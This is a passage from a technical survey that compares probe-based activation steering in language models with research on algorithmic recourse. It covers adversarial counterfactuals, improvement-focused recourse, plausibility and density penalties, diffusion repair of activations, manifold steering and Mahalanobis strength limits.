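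Dropout did not always help. Probes with the most dropout became less helpful when the optimiser pushed their loss very low. Tucker and colleagues suspect that this moved the activations off-distribution. In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the predictions by more than one percentage point at any level of dropout. One of these models already got 99% of a set of grammatically tricky examples right. Tucker and colleagues take the small effects as a sign that the two models may not use sentence structure for the task, but the edits may also have missed whatever form of it the models use.

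## How recourse research separates real changes from adversarial ones

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. Since 2017 researchers have built algorithms that compute such advice from the bank's classifier. They soon found that some changes flip the classifier's decision without making the applicant any more likely to repay, just as steering can change a probe's output without changing the concept it is meant to measure.

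### A refused loan

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, describe an applicant, Alice, whom a bank turns down for a mortgage largely because of a classifier that looks at her income, credit score, education and age. A counterfactual explanation might tell her that the answer would have been yes if she earned $10,000 more. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed finding such explanations by optimisation. Given the applicant's features x, the classifier f, the wanted decision y′ and a measure of distance d, they look for the point x′ that solves

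minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

For gradient descent, the constraint becomes a penalty:

minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

A larger λ puts more weight on the decision and less on staying close, so the algorithm raises λ until the decision changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank looks only at Alice's income, in units of $10,000, and at the length of a written statement about her finances, in pages. The score is

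income + 2 × pages − 8

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. Alice earns $40,000 and wrote one page, so she scores −2. If $10,000 and one page count as equal distances, the nearest point with a score of 0 has an income of $44,000 and 1.8 pages. Pages carry a large weight because careful people write long statements and also repay their loans. Writing more doesn't make Alice any more careful, though, and she would need $60,000 a year to keep up the payments. A raise to $60,000 with the statement unchanged would also bring her score to 0. But that is a change of 2 units instead of 0.89, so an algorithm that looks for the smallest change will never suggest it.

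### Nearly the same problem as an attack

Someone who wants to fool an image classifier solves almost the same problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method from 2017, minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

where ℓ(x′) is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change that flips the sign of the score. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples "formally equivalent" and argue that the difference lies in what the changes mean. To explain deep networks well, they conclude, researchers will have to work out what the hidden layers represent.

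Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the solutions lie. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, the shortest change that brings the score to a target s is

δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool takes exactly this step with s = 0, and the Carlini–Wagner attack takes it if c = (s − f(x))/‖w‖². With other settings the solutions differ, but the bound on the difference shrinks as the applicant's score approaches the target.

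Gao and colleagues' formula for steering with a linear probe matches DeepFool's term for term, so their method amounts to running DeepFool on the probe with a target other than zero.

The methods also agreed closely on real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared which features each method changed most in records of criminal defendants and of people's incomes. The average rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was at least 0.90. This could mean that recourse algorithms produce attacks, or that attacks on this kind of data produce decent recourse. We can only find out which by checking what happens to the applicant.

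### Whether the true label changes

*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial examples from useful recourse by whether the classifier's new answer is correct. In both cases, the changed applicant x′ is close to the original x, and the classifier's answer changes, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). If y(x′) is the true label of the changed applicant, then x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y(x′) and non-adversarial recourse when f(x′) = y(x′). The method used to find x′ doesn't matter, so an attack can produce good recourse, and a recourse algorithm can produce an adversarial example, as it does for Alice.

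Leemann and colleagues imagine a bank where a classifier scores applicants but a panel of experts makes the final decision. Advice that changes only the score is useless there, because the panel will refuse the applicant again.

They needed true labels for applicants who don't exist, so they set aside part of each dataset and labelled each new case by a vote of the five most similar cases in that part, comparing only some of the features. These votes stood in for the experts. They then ran three recourse algorithms and three attacks on small neural networks trained on data about law students, two groups of credit applicants and criminal defendants. If a change altered the classifier's decision but not the simulated experts', they made the change 10% larger and checked the experts' decision again, up to five times.

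Algorithms designed for recourse did not reliably outperform adversarial attacks. The two methods that usually did best were DiCE, a recourse algorithm that looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and PGD, one of the attacks that Canby and colleagues used on BERT's probes. The other two attacks often beat Wachter and colleagues' recourse method. Attack designers care less about keeping changes small, so attacks tend to make larger changes than necessary. A larger change is more likely to cross the experts' boundary as well as the classifier's. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the usual recourse methods put too much weight on minimizing the size of changes.

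Leemann and colleagues also tested the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues had argued that work on adversarial attacks lacked suitable distance measures, which would make distance the main difference between the two fields. Leemann and colleagues weighted distance so that changes to features that probably matter for the true label counted less and changes to the rest counted more. This helped most methods slightly, but the differences on the law-school data were not statistically significant.

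The classifier mattered more. Flipping a random quarter of the training labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only 1.5 to 5%, but it made the advice clearly more adversarial across datasets and methods. Training a network to resist attacks helped a lot on the law-school data and less elsewhere. If the same holds for probes, two probes with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how easily an edit fools them.

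The simulated experts are the weak point of these experiments. They are a second classifier built from other rows of the same table, much like a held-out probe. If the network and the voting neighbours both relied on a feature like the length of Alice's statement, padding the statement would count as real recourse. Restricting the vote to relevant features reduces this risk, but only if the researchers chose the right ones.

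### Being accepted and actually improving

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the classifier's decision, from improvement, a change in the real state that the classifier predicts. In one example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Cough drops may get an infected visitor past the screening without curing the infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

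Earlier work on causal recourse had already considered what happens when people act on advice, since changing one feature can change others. It looked for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(accepted | do(a), x) ≥ t

where do(a) means that the person brings about the change, as opposed to happening to have those features, and t is the required probability. König and colleagues replace acceptance with improvement:

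P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y is the real state, such as being able to repay, and γ is the required probability. An action can satisfy this condition only if it affects a cause of Y. For Alice, getting a raise counts, but a longer statement no longer does.

This condition is stricter in one respect than Leemann and colleagues' definition, in which y(x′) gives the same label to any two applicants with the same features. König and colleagues' probability also depends on who the applicant was before the change. Someone who writes 1.8 pages unprompted may well be careful, while Alice, who padded her statement to that length, is not, even though the bank sees the same features for both.

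König and colleagues compared the methods on data from simulated causal models, where they could compute what would really happen to each person. In one simulation, an employer predicts programming skill from features such as university degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse suggested only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The classifier then accepted the applicants even though they were no better at programming. In all three simulations where such gaming was possible and took little effort, these methods had improvement rates close to zero. Improvement-focused recourse suggested getting a degree or work experience, which took more effort but did make people suitable for the job.

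Gaming also stops working when the bank or employer trains a new classifier. König and colleagues found that other classifiers trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, were unlikely to accept people who had followed the acceptance-focused advice. A follow-up, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), studies a further reason, which is that the advice changes the data. If many applicants use tools that create commits automatically, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained classifier will give it less weight. In a test based on real college data, acceptance of people who had followed the usual advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining, but it didn't fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The test was built to make gaming attractive, with one cause and one effect that was easier to change, so it shows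 how bad the problem can get, not how common it is.

Improvement-focused recourse requires either all the equations that generate the data or a graph of what causes what. The graph is enough only under the assumption that no hidden factor affects several variables at once. König and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of causal knowledge is readily available in practice.

### Keeping the change realistic

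Most recourse researchers have settled for the weaker requirement that x′ look like a real applicant. Verma and colleagues express it as an extra term in the objective that grows as x′ moves away from the training data. The hope is that a classifier is mostly right about people like those in its training data, so a realistic applicant it approves will usually deserve approval. Leemann and colleagues also suggest requiring realism as a route to non-adversarial recourse, though they didn't test it.

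One way to enforce realism is to search only among points that a generative model can produce. C-CHVAE, a method from 2020, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the data. The encoder I compresses an applicant's features into a short code, and the decoder G turns a code back into features. The method then solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(G(I(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x)

C-CHVAE samples codes near the applicant's own, decodes each one and runs the classifier on the result. It can hold features such as age fixed. Because the decoder produces every candidate, feature combinations that never occur in the data should be rare. However, this manifold constraint does not rule out attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that if no features are fixed and both methods use the same networks, C-CHVAE has the same objective as an attack that searches for "natural" adversarial examples. In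 their experiments, the average rank correlation between the two methods' changes was between 0.90 and 1.00.

Density penalties work with an estimate p(x) of how common each kind of applicant is. The search can subtract a multiple of log p(x′) from the quantity it minimises, or reject any x′ whose density is too low. Normalizing flows are one source of such estimates. A flow is an invertible network T that turns data into simple random noise with a known density q, which gives

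log p(x) = log q(T(x)) + log |det ∂T/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much T stretches or squeezes space around x. A 2021 method searches for counterfactuals in the flow's noise space and maps the results back.

FACE, from 2020, also looks for a path from the applicant to an accepted case that stays where the data is dense, so that each step is realistic too. Alice's path might run through real customers who each earn a little more than the last. There is some evidence for the general approach. According to Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, a 2021 comparison found that more plausible counterfactuals are typically more robust as well.

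Plausibility checks are simpler, because they need no model of the whole distribution. The most common one measures the distance from x′ to the nearest real example of the wanted class. Altmeyer and colleagues use the average distance to a sample of such examples, in case the nearest one is itself an oddity:

implausibility(x′) = average of d(x′, xᵢ) over real examples xᵢ of the wanted class

An outlier score compares how crowded the data is around x′ with how crowded it is around the neighbours of x′. A prototype check measures the distance from x′ to a typical member of the class, such as the class average. Researchers can use these measures to discard bad counterfactuals after generating them, or add the measures to the objective as penalties.

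None of this would help Alice. Plenty of real applicants earn about $44,000 and write almost two pages, and most of them may well repay. The suggested point lies in the middle of the data, but the advice is still bad because those applicants differ from Alice in how careful they are, which the bank doesn't measure.

### Objections to plausibility

Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, make the related complaint that density shows only that x′ could be some person, while the advice has to work for the person receiving it. They also point out that density favours majorities. If the data includes ethnicity, it will be densest around the largest group, so a search for dense regions may give everyone else worse explanations. They argue this from an example and don't measure the effect, but it follows quite directly from how the density penalty works.

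Their alternative is to compare the suggested change with changes that people have actually gone through. They take records of the same people at two points in time, compute the differences Dᵢ, and average

‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖

over the few most similar differences. A small value means that others have made much the same change. They apply it to hospital records that contain measurements at admission and again four hours later. They acknowledge that such records don't show whether anyone brought the changes about on purpose, so a change that often happens may still be poor advice.

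Altmeyer and colleagues object that a generative model can make an explanation look sensible even when the classifier's behaviour is not. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method that minimises the classifier's uncertainty returned something that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder as C-CHVAE does, returned a much more convincing seven. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven. A user who saw only the REVISE image would conclude that the network has learned what sevens look like, even though it also classifies a barely altered nine as a seven.

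They therefore measure faithfulness, meaning how well a counterfactual fits what the classifier has learned about a class. To sample what it has learned, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the logit for that class, adding a little more noise each time. They define unfaithfulness as the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Their method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual objective. One is the negative logit of the target class, which they treat as an energy that is low for inputs that fit what the classifier has learned about the class. The other is a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.

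These are their results on California housing data, where lower numbers are better. The joint energy models had learned to generate data as well as classify it.

| Classifier | Method | Distance from real examples | Distance from the classifier's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
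| Joint energy models | Wachter | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE halved the distance from real examples but hardly came any closer to what the networks had learned, so the realism came from the autoencoder. With joint energy models, REVISE and ECCCo improved on both measures because these models had learned something closer to the real data. ECCCo's lead in the last column for ordinary networks deserves less weight, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that generates the samples. On the handwritten digits, the methods barely differed in faithfulness.

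In his thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Altmeyer calls inducing plausibility "at all costs" a misguided paradigm for explainable AI. He instead uses faithful counterfactuals during training so that the classifier learns to give plausible explanations. This fits Leemann and colleagues' finding that a better classifier improves recourse more than a better distance measure does.

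ECCCo's energy penalty wouldn't work for a linear probe, because the penalty would just be the probe's logit, and applying it would only strengthen the push. Altmeyer and colleagues already saw ECCCo overshoot at some settings.

### Counterfactual search on frozen encoders

Most of this research concerns tables and images. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, moved the search into the internal representations of pretrained networks. They froze encoders such as BERT and CLIP and trained a linear classifier, or linear probe, on each one's output. Starting from the representation of an image or a text, they followed the gradient towards the second most likely class. The search stayed within a fixed radius and ended when the prediction flipped or it reached the step limit.

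They call a flip supported if it ends close to representations of real examples from the new class, measured mainly by the distance to the 20th nearest such example. They also estimate each representation's distance from the decision boundary by dividing the gap between the top two logits by the length of the gap's gradient. Together, these two distances predicted the search's outcome far better than the classifier's accuracy did. Models with more flips generally had more supported flips. On chest X-rays, where the classes are hard to separate, the search often found no flip.

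The most relevant result for probes comes from retraining only the linear classifier. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was the same to two decimal places across retrained classifiers, but the share of successful searches varied by 33 percentage points. For one combination of an image encoder and a text encoder, accuracy varied by 2 points and success by 59. Success varied much less for other combinations, by as little as 6 points. So even with the encoder unchanged, a small edit to the same activations can change the class assigned by one probe but not by another equally accurate one.

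The gaps between encoders were even larger, up to 65 points on handwritten digits for two encoders whose accuracy differed by only one point. These gaps are harder to interpret because every encoder had the same search radius within a dataset, and a radius that is large for one encoder may be very small for another whose representations are more spread out.

Gemou and colleagues also tried penalising the distance to the nearest examples of the new class. When they tried to turn an eight into a three without the penalty, the search failed and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from examples of threes. With the penalty, the prediction flipped and the distance was 6.06. They had also rescaled the step size and the radius, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

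A supported flip still falls short of a real change. The linear classifier is the last step in these systems, so there is no later computation for the edit to change or leave unchanged. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a flip in representation space doesn't guarantee a sensible change to the input.

### From applicants to activations

The terms of recourse research translate to steering as follows:

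| Recourse | Steering with a probe |
|---|---|
| The applicant's features | The activation |
| The bank's classifier | The probe |
| The counterfactual | The edited activation |
| The cost of the change | The length of the edit, or its side effect |
| Acceptance | A higher probe score |
| The true label | What the model then does |
| Improvement | A changed concept, with the behaviour it brings |
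| An adversarial example | A probe-fooling edit |
| A feature that only signals repayment | Information that the probe reads and later layers don't use |
| A realistic applicant | An activation from the natural distribution |

The objections also apply to steering. A generative model trained on activations could make an edit look natural while hiding that the probe had learned the wrong thing. That may not matter to someone who only wants to steer, but it would mislead someone who uses the edit to find out what the probe detects. Asemota and Hooker's check would compare the edit with the differences between activations on pairs of real texts. As a counterpart to retraining after recourse, a researcher could label edited activations by what the model then wrote, add them to the training data and retrain the probe. The new probe should give less weight to directions that had raised the old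 probe's score without any other effect.

The main difference between recourse and steering is how easily the true label can be observed. A bank can't see how Alice would have behaved with a higher income or a longer statement. It can lend her the money and wait for years, but it then learns about only one version of her. That is why Leemann and colleagues had to take a vote among similar cases, and why König and colleagues worked with simulations in 2022. In steering, the true label is what the model does after the edit, and a researcher can observe it within seconds by running the same prompt with and without the edit.

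Running the model also supplies the causal knowledge that recourse usually lacks. The weights of the later layers define the equations that turn an activation into an output, so a researcher who inserts an edited activation performs the intervention do(a) exactly. Improvement-focused steering would look for the smallest edit that makes the intended behaviour likely enough, regardless of the probe's output. Khorasani and colleagues' method, which follows the gradient of the output words' logits, comes close to this. But the weights don't determine which behaviour counts as evidence of the concept. For a plural subject, the choice between "is" and "are" is an obvious test, but for politeness or honesty, someone has to decide what to look for in the text.

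## Applying the remedies to activations

To use the recourse remedies for steering, a researcher adds penalties to the loss that supplies the edit. The edited activation h′ is then the solution to

minimise L(g(h′)) + α‖h′ − h‖² + βU(h′)

L is the probe loss, as before. The second term keeps the edit small, and U(h′) grows as the activation moves away from the natural distribution. The weights α and β balance the terms. With β = 0, this is essentially Wachter and colleagues' recourse objective. Choosing U is hard because nobody has a formula for which activations are natural. Some researchers avoid the choice by repairing the activation after the edit, or by moving it only along a curve through natural activations.

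### Staying close to the original predictions

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this idea to steer GPT-2 towards topics and sentiments. Before each new token, the method takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on the stored attention keys and values for earlier tokens, to raise the score of an attribute model. For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and the score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives them. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier on GPT-2's final activations.

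Dathathri and colleagues warn that this procedure, left unchecked, quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability. They use two safeguards. The first adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions to the loss, with a weight of 0.01. The second draws each token from a blend of the two distributions:

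p(token) ∝ p_steered(token)^γ × p_original(token)^(1−γ)

with γ between 0.8 and 0.95.

Human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered texts and 39.6% of steered ones. Generating several unsteered texts and keeping the one the attribute model scored highest gave 41.5%, so the attribute model was about as useful for selecting texts as for editing activations. Steering and selecting together gave 73.7%. A separate classifier trained on other film reviews showed smaller differences. Steering alone lowered the judges' fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Both steered versions used both safeguards, so these results don't show how much the safeguards helped.

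The divergence penalty protects the text but doesn't prevent probe-fooling edits. An edit that raises the probe's score without changing the predictions has zero divergence, so the penalty favours it over an edit that works. The danger is smaller in Dathathri and colleagues' method because the attribute score depends heavily on what GPT-2 is about to write. The topic score consists of output probabilities, and the sentiment classifier reads activations computed after a blend of likely next tokens has been fed back into the model. A probe on a middle layer has no such link to the output, and a similar penalty led the search against Gemma's activation oracle to a "bird" vector that produced no text about birds. U therefore has to measure how natural the activation is, rather than how little the output has changed.

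### Denoising a steered activation

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model to generate activations, much as image generators learn to produce pictures. Training takes a natural activation z₀ and random noise ε, and mixes them:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean activation) to 1 (pure noise). A network takes z_t and t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from pure noise and repeatedly taking small steps against the predicted direction produces a new activation.

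Luo and colleagues trained the diffusion network on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model processing web text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the network has 3.4 billion parameters, so using it adds substantial computation. They checked the generated activations with the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of two sets, so it could miss errors in the finer shape of the distribution. The distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations.

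The repair mixes a steered activation half and half with noise (t = 0.5), and the network then removes the noise in 20 steps. The network fills in what the noise hid with what is typical of natural activations. Adding more noise allows the network to correct more of the edit but destroys more of the original information. Some information is lost even when the activations are unsteered. Replacing them with denoised versions raised the language model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting activations into separate features.

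Luo and colleagues applied this repair to steering with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, with the mean difference for sentiment, and with vectors for character traits such as being evil. In every setting, a judge model rated the text as showing more of the concept than with plain steering at the same level of fluency. With the "evil" vector, for example, repaired steering at strength 3 was as fluent as plain steering at strength 2. For sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. Diffusion models trained with more computation also gave better results.

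This is good evidence that strong steering does some of its damage by pushing activations off-distribution. It is only weak evidence about probe-fooling, because every edit was a fixed vector and none was found by optimising a probe's score. An edit that fools a probe may be very short. If it runs in a direction where activations hardly vary, the added noise would be much larger than the edit, and the repair would probably erase most of it. The probe's score would then fall back towards its old value. That would expose the edit but not produce the intended behaviour. Luo and colleagues also suggest using the diffusion model's loss to flag unusual activations, and that loss could serve as U in the objective.

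### Following a curve through natural activations

When a concept has many values, a straight line between two of them may pass through activations that the model never produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They took activations from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared two routes between days such as Tuesday and Friday, one along the curve and the other along a straight line. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each route and recorded the model's probabilities for the seven days.

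Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and words that weren't days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions on unedited questions. The distance between a steered distribution p and a point q on that curve is

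d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when the distributions match, and about 0.11 for a 50–50 split against a 90–10 split. They took the distance to the nearest point on the curve and averaged it over the route. These are the results, where lower is more natural:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
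| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both routes start and end at the same two average activations and differ only in the points between them. Someone who only wanted to steer the model to Friday could insert Friday's average activation directly. The curve matters when the target is an intermediate value, or when a researcher doesn't know how far to move the activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, with no penalty for leaving the curve. For days of the week, the activations they found followed the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. Optimising for behaviour thus led towards natural activations, and there is no reason to expect the same from optimising for a probe's score. However, the search covered only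 the first 32 of the 64 dimensions, so the activations could not have ended up very far from the curve.

They describe the curve as the shortest path when each step counts as longer where natural activations are sparse. FACE uses the same idea to find a path through real bank customers. They could see the result of steering in one model, a small network they trained to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill. When they steered its internal representation of the car's position along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the slope, but along the straight line it blurred and then suddenly appeared at the end.

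*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) includes steering with probes in a similar comparison. Llama-3.2-1B reads a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 of them its predictions for the next number closely match that distribution. The task was to steer the model from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the mean difference between activations for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far more spread out. Steering along the difference between the weights of a probe for 700 and a probe for 300 had the same problem. Steering along a curve through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

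So the mean difference is not always safe either. It gets the average change between two values of a concept right, but a point halfway between them may not be an activation the model would compute. Both straight edits changed the predictions, so neither was a case of probe-fooling, but they also changed a second property that should have stayed fixed.

Sarfati and colleagues found a second remedy that starts from the probes. They trained the probes to recognise means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and the weights changed gradually from one mean to the next. Steering with a direction that shifts smoothly through this family of probes kept the spread close to 100, at least for means between 300 and 500.

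Fitting a curve requires labelled averages and a known order, such as the days of the week, and most concepts that people want to steer have neither. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder instead. Its encoder learns to place two activations close together if the model gives similar output distributions for them, so a straight line between two codes decodes to a curved path between activations. The method needs a list of the relevant words, such as the seven days, but no labels for individual prompts. On the four tasks above, its outputs were more natural than those of both the straight line and the fitted curve for days and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural for letters and ages. Its final activation raised the probability of the intended answer on all four tasks, to between 1.4 and 5.7 times what the better of the older methods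 achieved.

Distances learned from outputs are useful for choosing a path, but they would make a poor U. Two activations that lead to the same output are close together under these distances, so a probe-fooling edit would count as no movement, and the divergence penalty has the same problem.

### What a density penalty does to a linear probe's edit

For a linear probe, we can work out exactly how a density penalty changes the edit. Suppose natural activations within each class have a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The log density then falls with the square of the Mahalanobis distance. For an edit δ that starts at the class average, this distance is

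d(δ) = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

It measures δ in units of the data's spread, so a δ of a given length counts for less in directions where activations vary more.

Now look for the edit that raises the probe's score w · δ the most while d(δ) stays within a limit. At the best δ, the gradient of the score is proportional to the gradient of the squared distance, so w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ, and therefore

δ ∝ Σw

The optimal linear probe has w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ. Substituting this gives

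δ ∝ ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

The best edit is the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues also multiply by Σ to turn a filter into a pattern, so the density limit makes the same correction automatically.

Applied to the three edits in the earlier two-coordinate example, the distances are as follows:

| Edit | Length | Mahalanobis distance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the mean difference | 1 | 3.20 | 1 |
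| Along the probe direction | 0.206 | 3.36 | 0.042 |
| Second coordinate only, downwards | 0.21 | 3.37 | 0 |

The penalty ranks the three edits correctly, but their scores differ by only about 5%, so an edit with the full intended effect looks barely more natural than one with no effect. The natural activations in this example form a long, narrow band, and most of each edit's distance comes from crossing it.

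Ordinary length favours the probe direction by a factor of almost five, so the balance between the two penalties decides the outcome. If we minimise α‖δ‖² + βd(δ)² for a fixed rise in the score, the same calculation gives

δ ∝ (Σ + (β/α)I)⁻¹Δμ

With equal weights, the edit in the example changes the output by 0.54, about half of what it should.

Sadeghi and Becker used this same family of directions in their experiments, with λ in place of β/α. Steering worked best when λ was large, which suggests giving the density penalty a large weight relative to the size penalty.

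U shouldn't replace the size penalty altogether. If U is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the edited activation to a class average μ, and α is zero, the solution is μ plus a multiple of Σw, whatever the original activation was. Every restaurant review would then get the same edited activation, and the model would lose the details about the soup and the waiter along with the negative sentiment.

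A density penalty works much better in the earlier example of a model that stores grammatical number twice. The two copies always agree in natural activations, so an edit that changes only the unused copy gets an infinite penalty. The penalised edit therefore has to change both copies, which switches the verb between singular and plural.

The same formula gives a low-compute correction for a multi-layer probe. For a small step, the best direction under the limit is Σ times the probe's gradient. If the training activations don't vary in some direction, multiplying by Σ removes the gradient's component in that direction, including anything left over from the probe's random starting weights.

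But one covariance matrix describes a single ellipsoid, and natural activations may form separate clusters or a curve. In the invented Othello example, activations lie near the four corners (±1, ±1). Their average is (0, 0), where the Mahalanobis distance is zero, so a penalty based on Σ would be lowest there even though the model never produces an activation at that point.

### Setting the strength by the distribution

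Vogels and his co-authors use the Mahalanobis distance for a narrower purpose. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, fix the direction v as the mean difference and let the distance decide only how far to push. They collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the wanted behaviour, reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and find the distance ε that contains 95% of them. The strength a is the largest value that keeps h + av within ε of the average of these activations. The squared distance is quadratic in a, so the limit becomes

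Aa² + Ba + C = 0, with a = (−B + √(B² − 4AC)) / 2A

If the line never enters the allowed region, they set a = −B/2A, where the line comes closest to it. They recompute the strength for every token at every layer where v separates the two kinds of prompt well enough.

One of the comparison methods, MERA, pushes along the same v until v · h reaches a fixed target. This amounts to Gao and colleagues' formula with the mean difference as the probe, so the comparison comes close to testing a density limit against a probe target. GPT-4.1 judged the generated text. The table gives averages over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first number is the share of unwanted responses that steering corrected or, if negative, the share of good responses it spoiled. The number in brackets is perplexity, which is lower for more plausible text.

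| Task | Density limit | Classifier target (MERA) | Fixed strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.25 (4.5) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.06 (4.2) |
| Short-sighted rewards | 0.52 (3.9) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.05 (3.6) |
| Refusal | 0.86 (5.8) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.84 (5.1) |

The main advantage of the density limit is that it never fails badly. The classifier target did about equally well on two of the three tasks, but on refusals it made Gemma-2-2B's text break down into repeated fragments. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to steering that was too strong, and the average strengths they report for that model support this (0.28 for MERA and 0.12 for their method). But they had calibrated MERA's target on spotting spam text messages and used it for every task, so a badly chosen target could explain the failure as well as the lack of a density limit does. On refusals, a fixed strength of 1 matched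 the density limit and gave more plausible text.

On Gemma-2-2B, steering worked slightly better with looser limits. This is unsurprising because the limit mainly protects the quality of the text, while this measure counts only the behaviour.

The PCA step would be risky if the same limit were applied to a probe's gradient. Vogels and colleagues keep only enough directions to cover 40% of the variance, because distances become unreliable in high dimensions. This is harmless when the direction is fixed, but a probe often gains its accuracy from the low-variance directions that PCA discards. In the two-coordinate example, a single principal component holds 99.6% of the variance. Measured along that component alone, the mean difference has a distance of 0.96, the useless edit 0.04 and the probe-direction edit 0.004, so the mean difference now looks the least natural even though it is the only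 edit that changes the output as intended.

### Quick checks on the edited activation

A researcher who doesn't want to model the distribution can at least compare the activation before and after the edit. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) did this for LEHD, a transformer that plans a short route through a set of points. Linear probes could predict which points LEHD would visit several steps later. The researchers took the second-best next point, let LEHD continue the route from there, and pushed the representations of the points two to five steps ahead along the probes' weights. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second-best point, although they had not edited that point's representation. Random directions of the same length had no comparable effect.

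To check whether the edits had pushed the representations off-distribution, they reported three numbers at each strength:

| Strength | Length after ÷ length before | Cosine between before and after | Length of edit ÷ length before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

Each number misses some information about the edit. The ratio of lengths barely changes when the edit is at right angles to the activation. Even an edit a quarter as long as the activation would raise it only to 1.03. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so doubling the activation would leave it at 1. The relative size of the edit doesn't reflect its direction, and a 25% change could be routine in one direction and unprecedented in another.

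The three numbers also overlap. If n is the ratio of lengths, c the cosine and r the relative size, then for any single activation

r² = 1 + n² − 2nc

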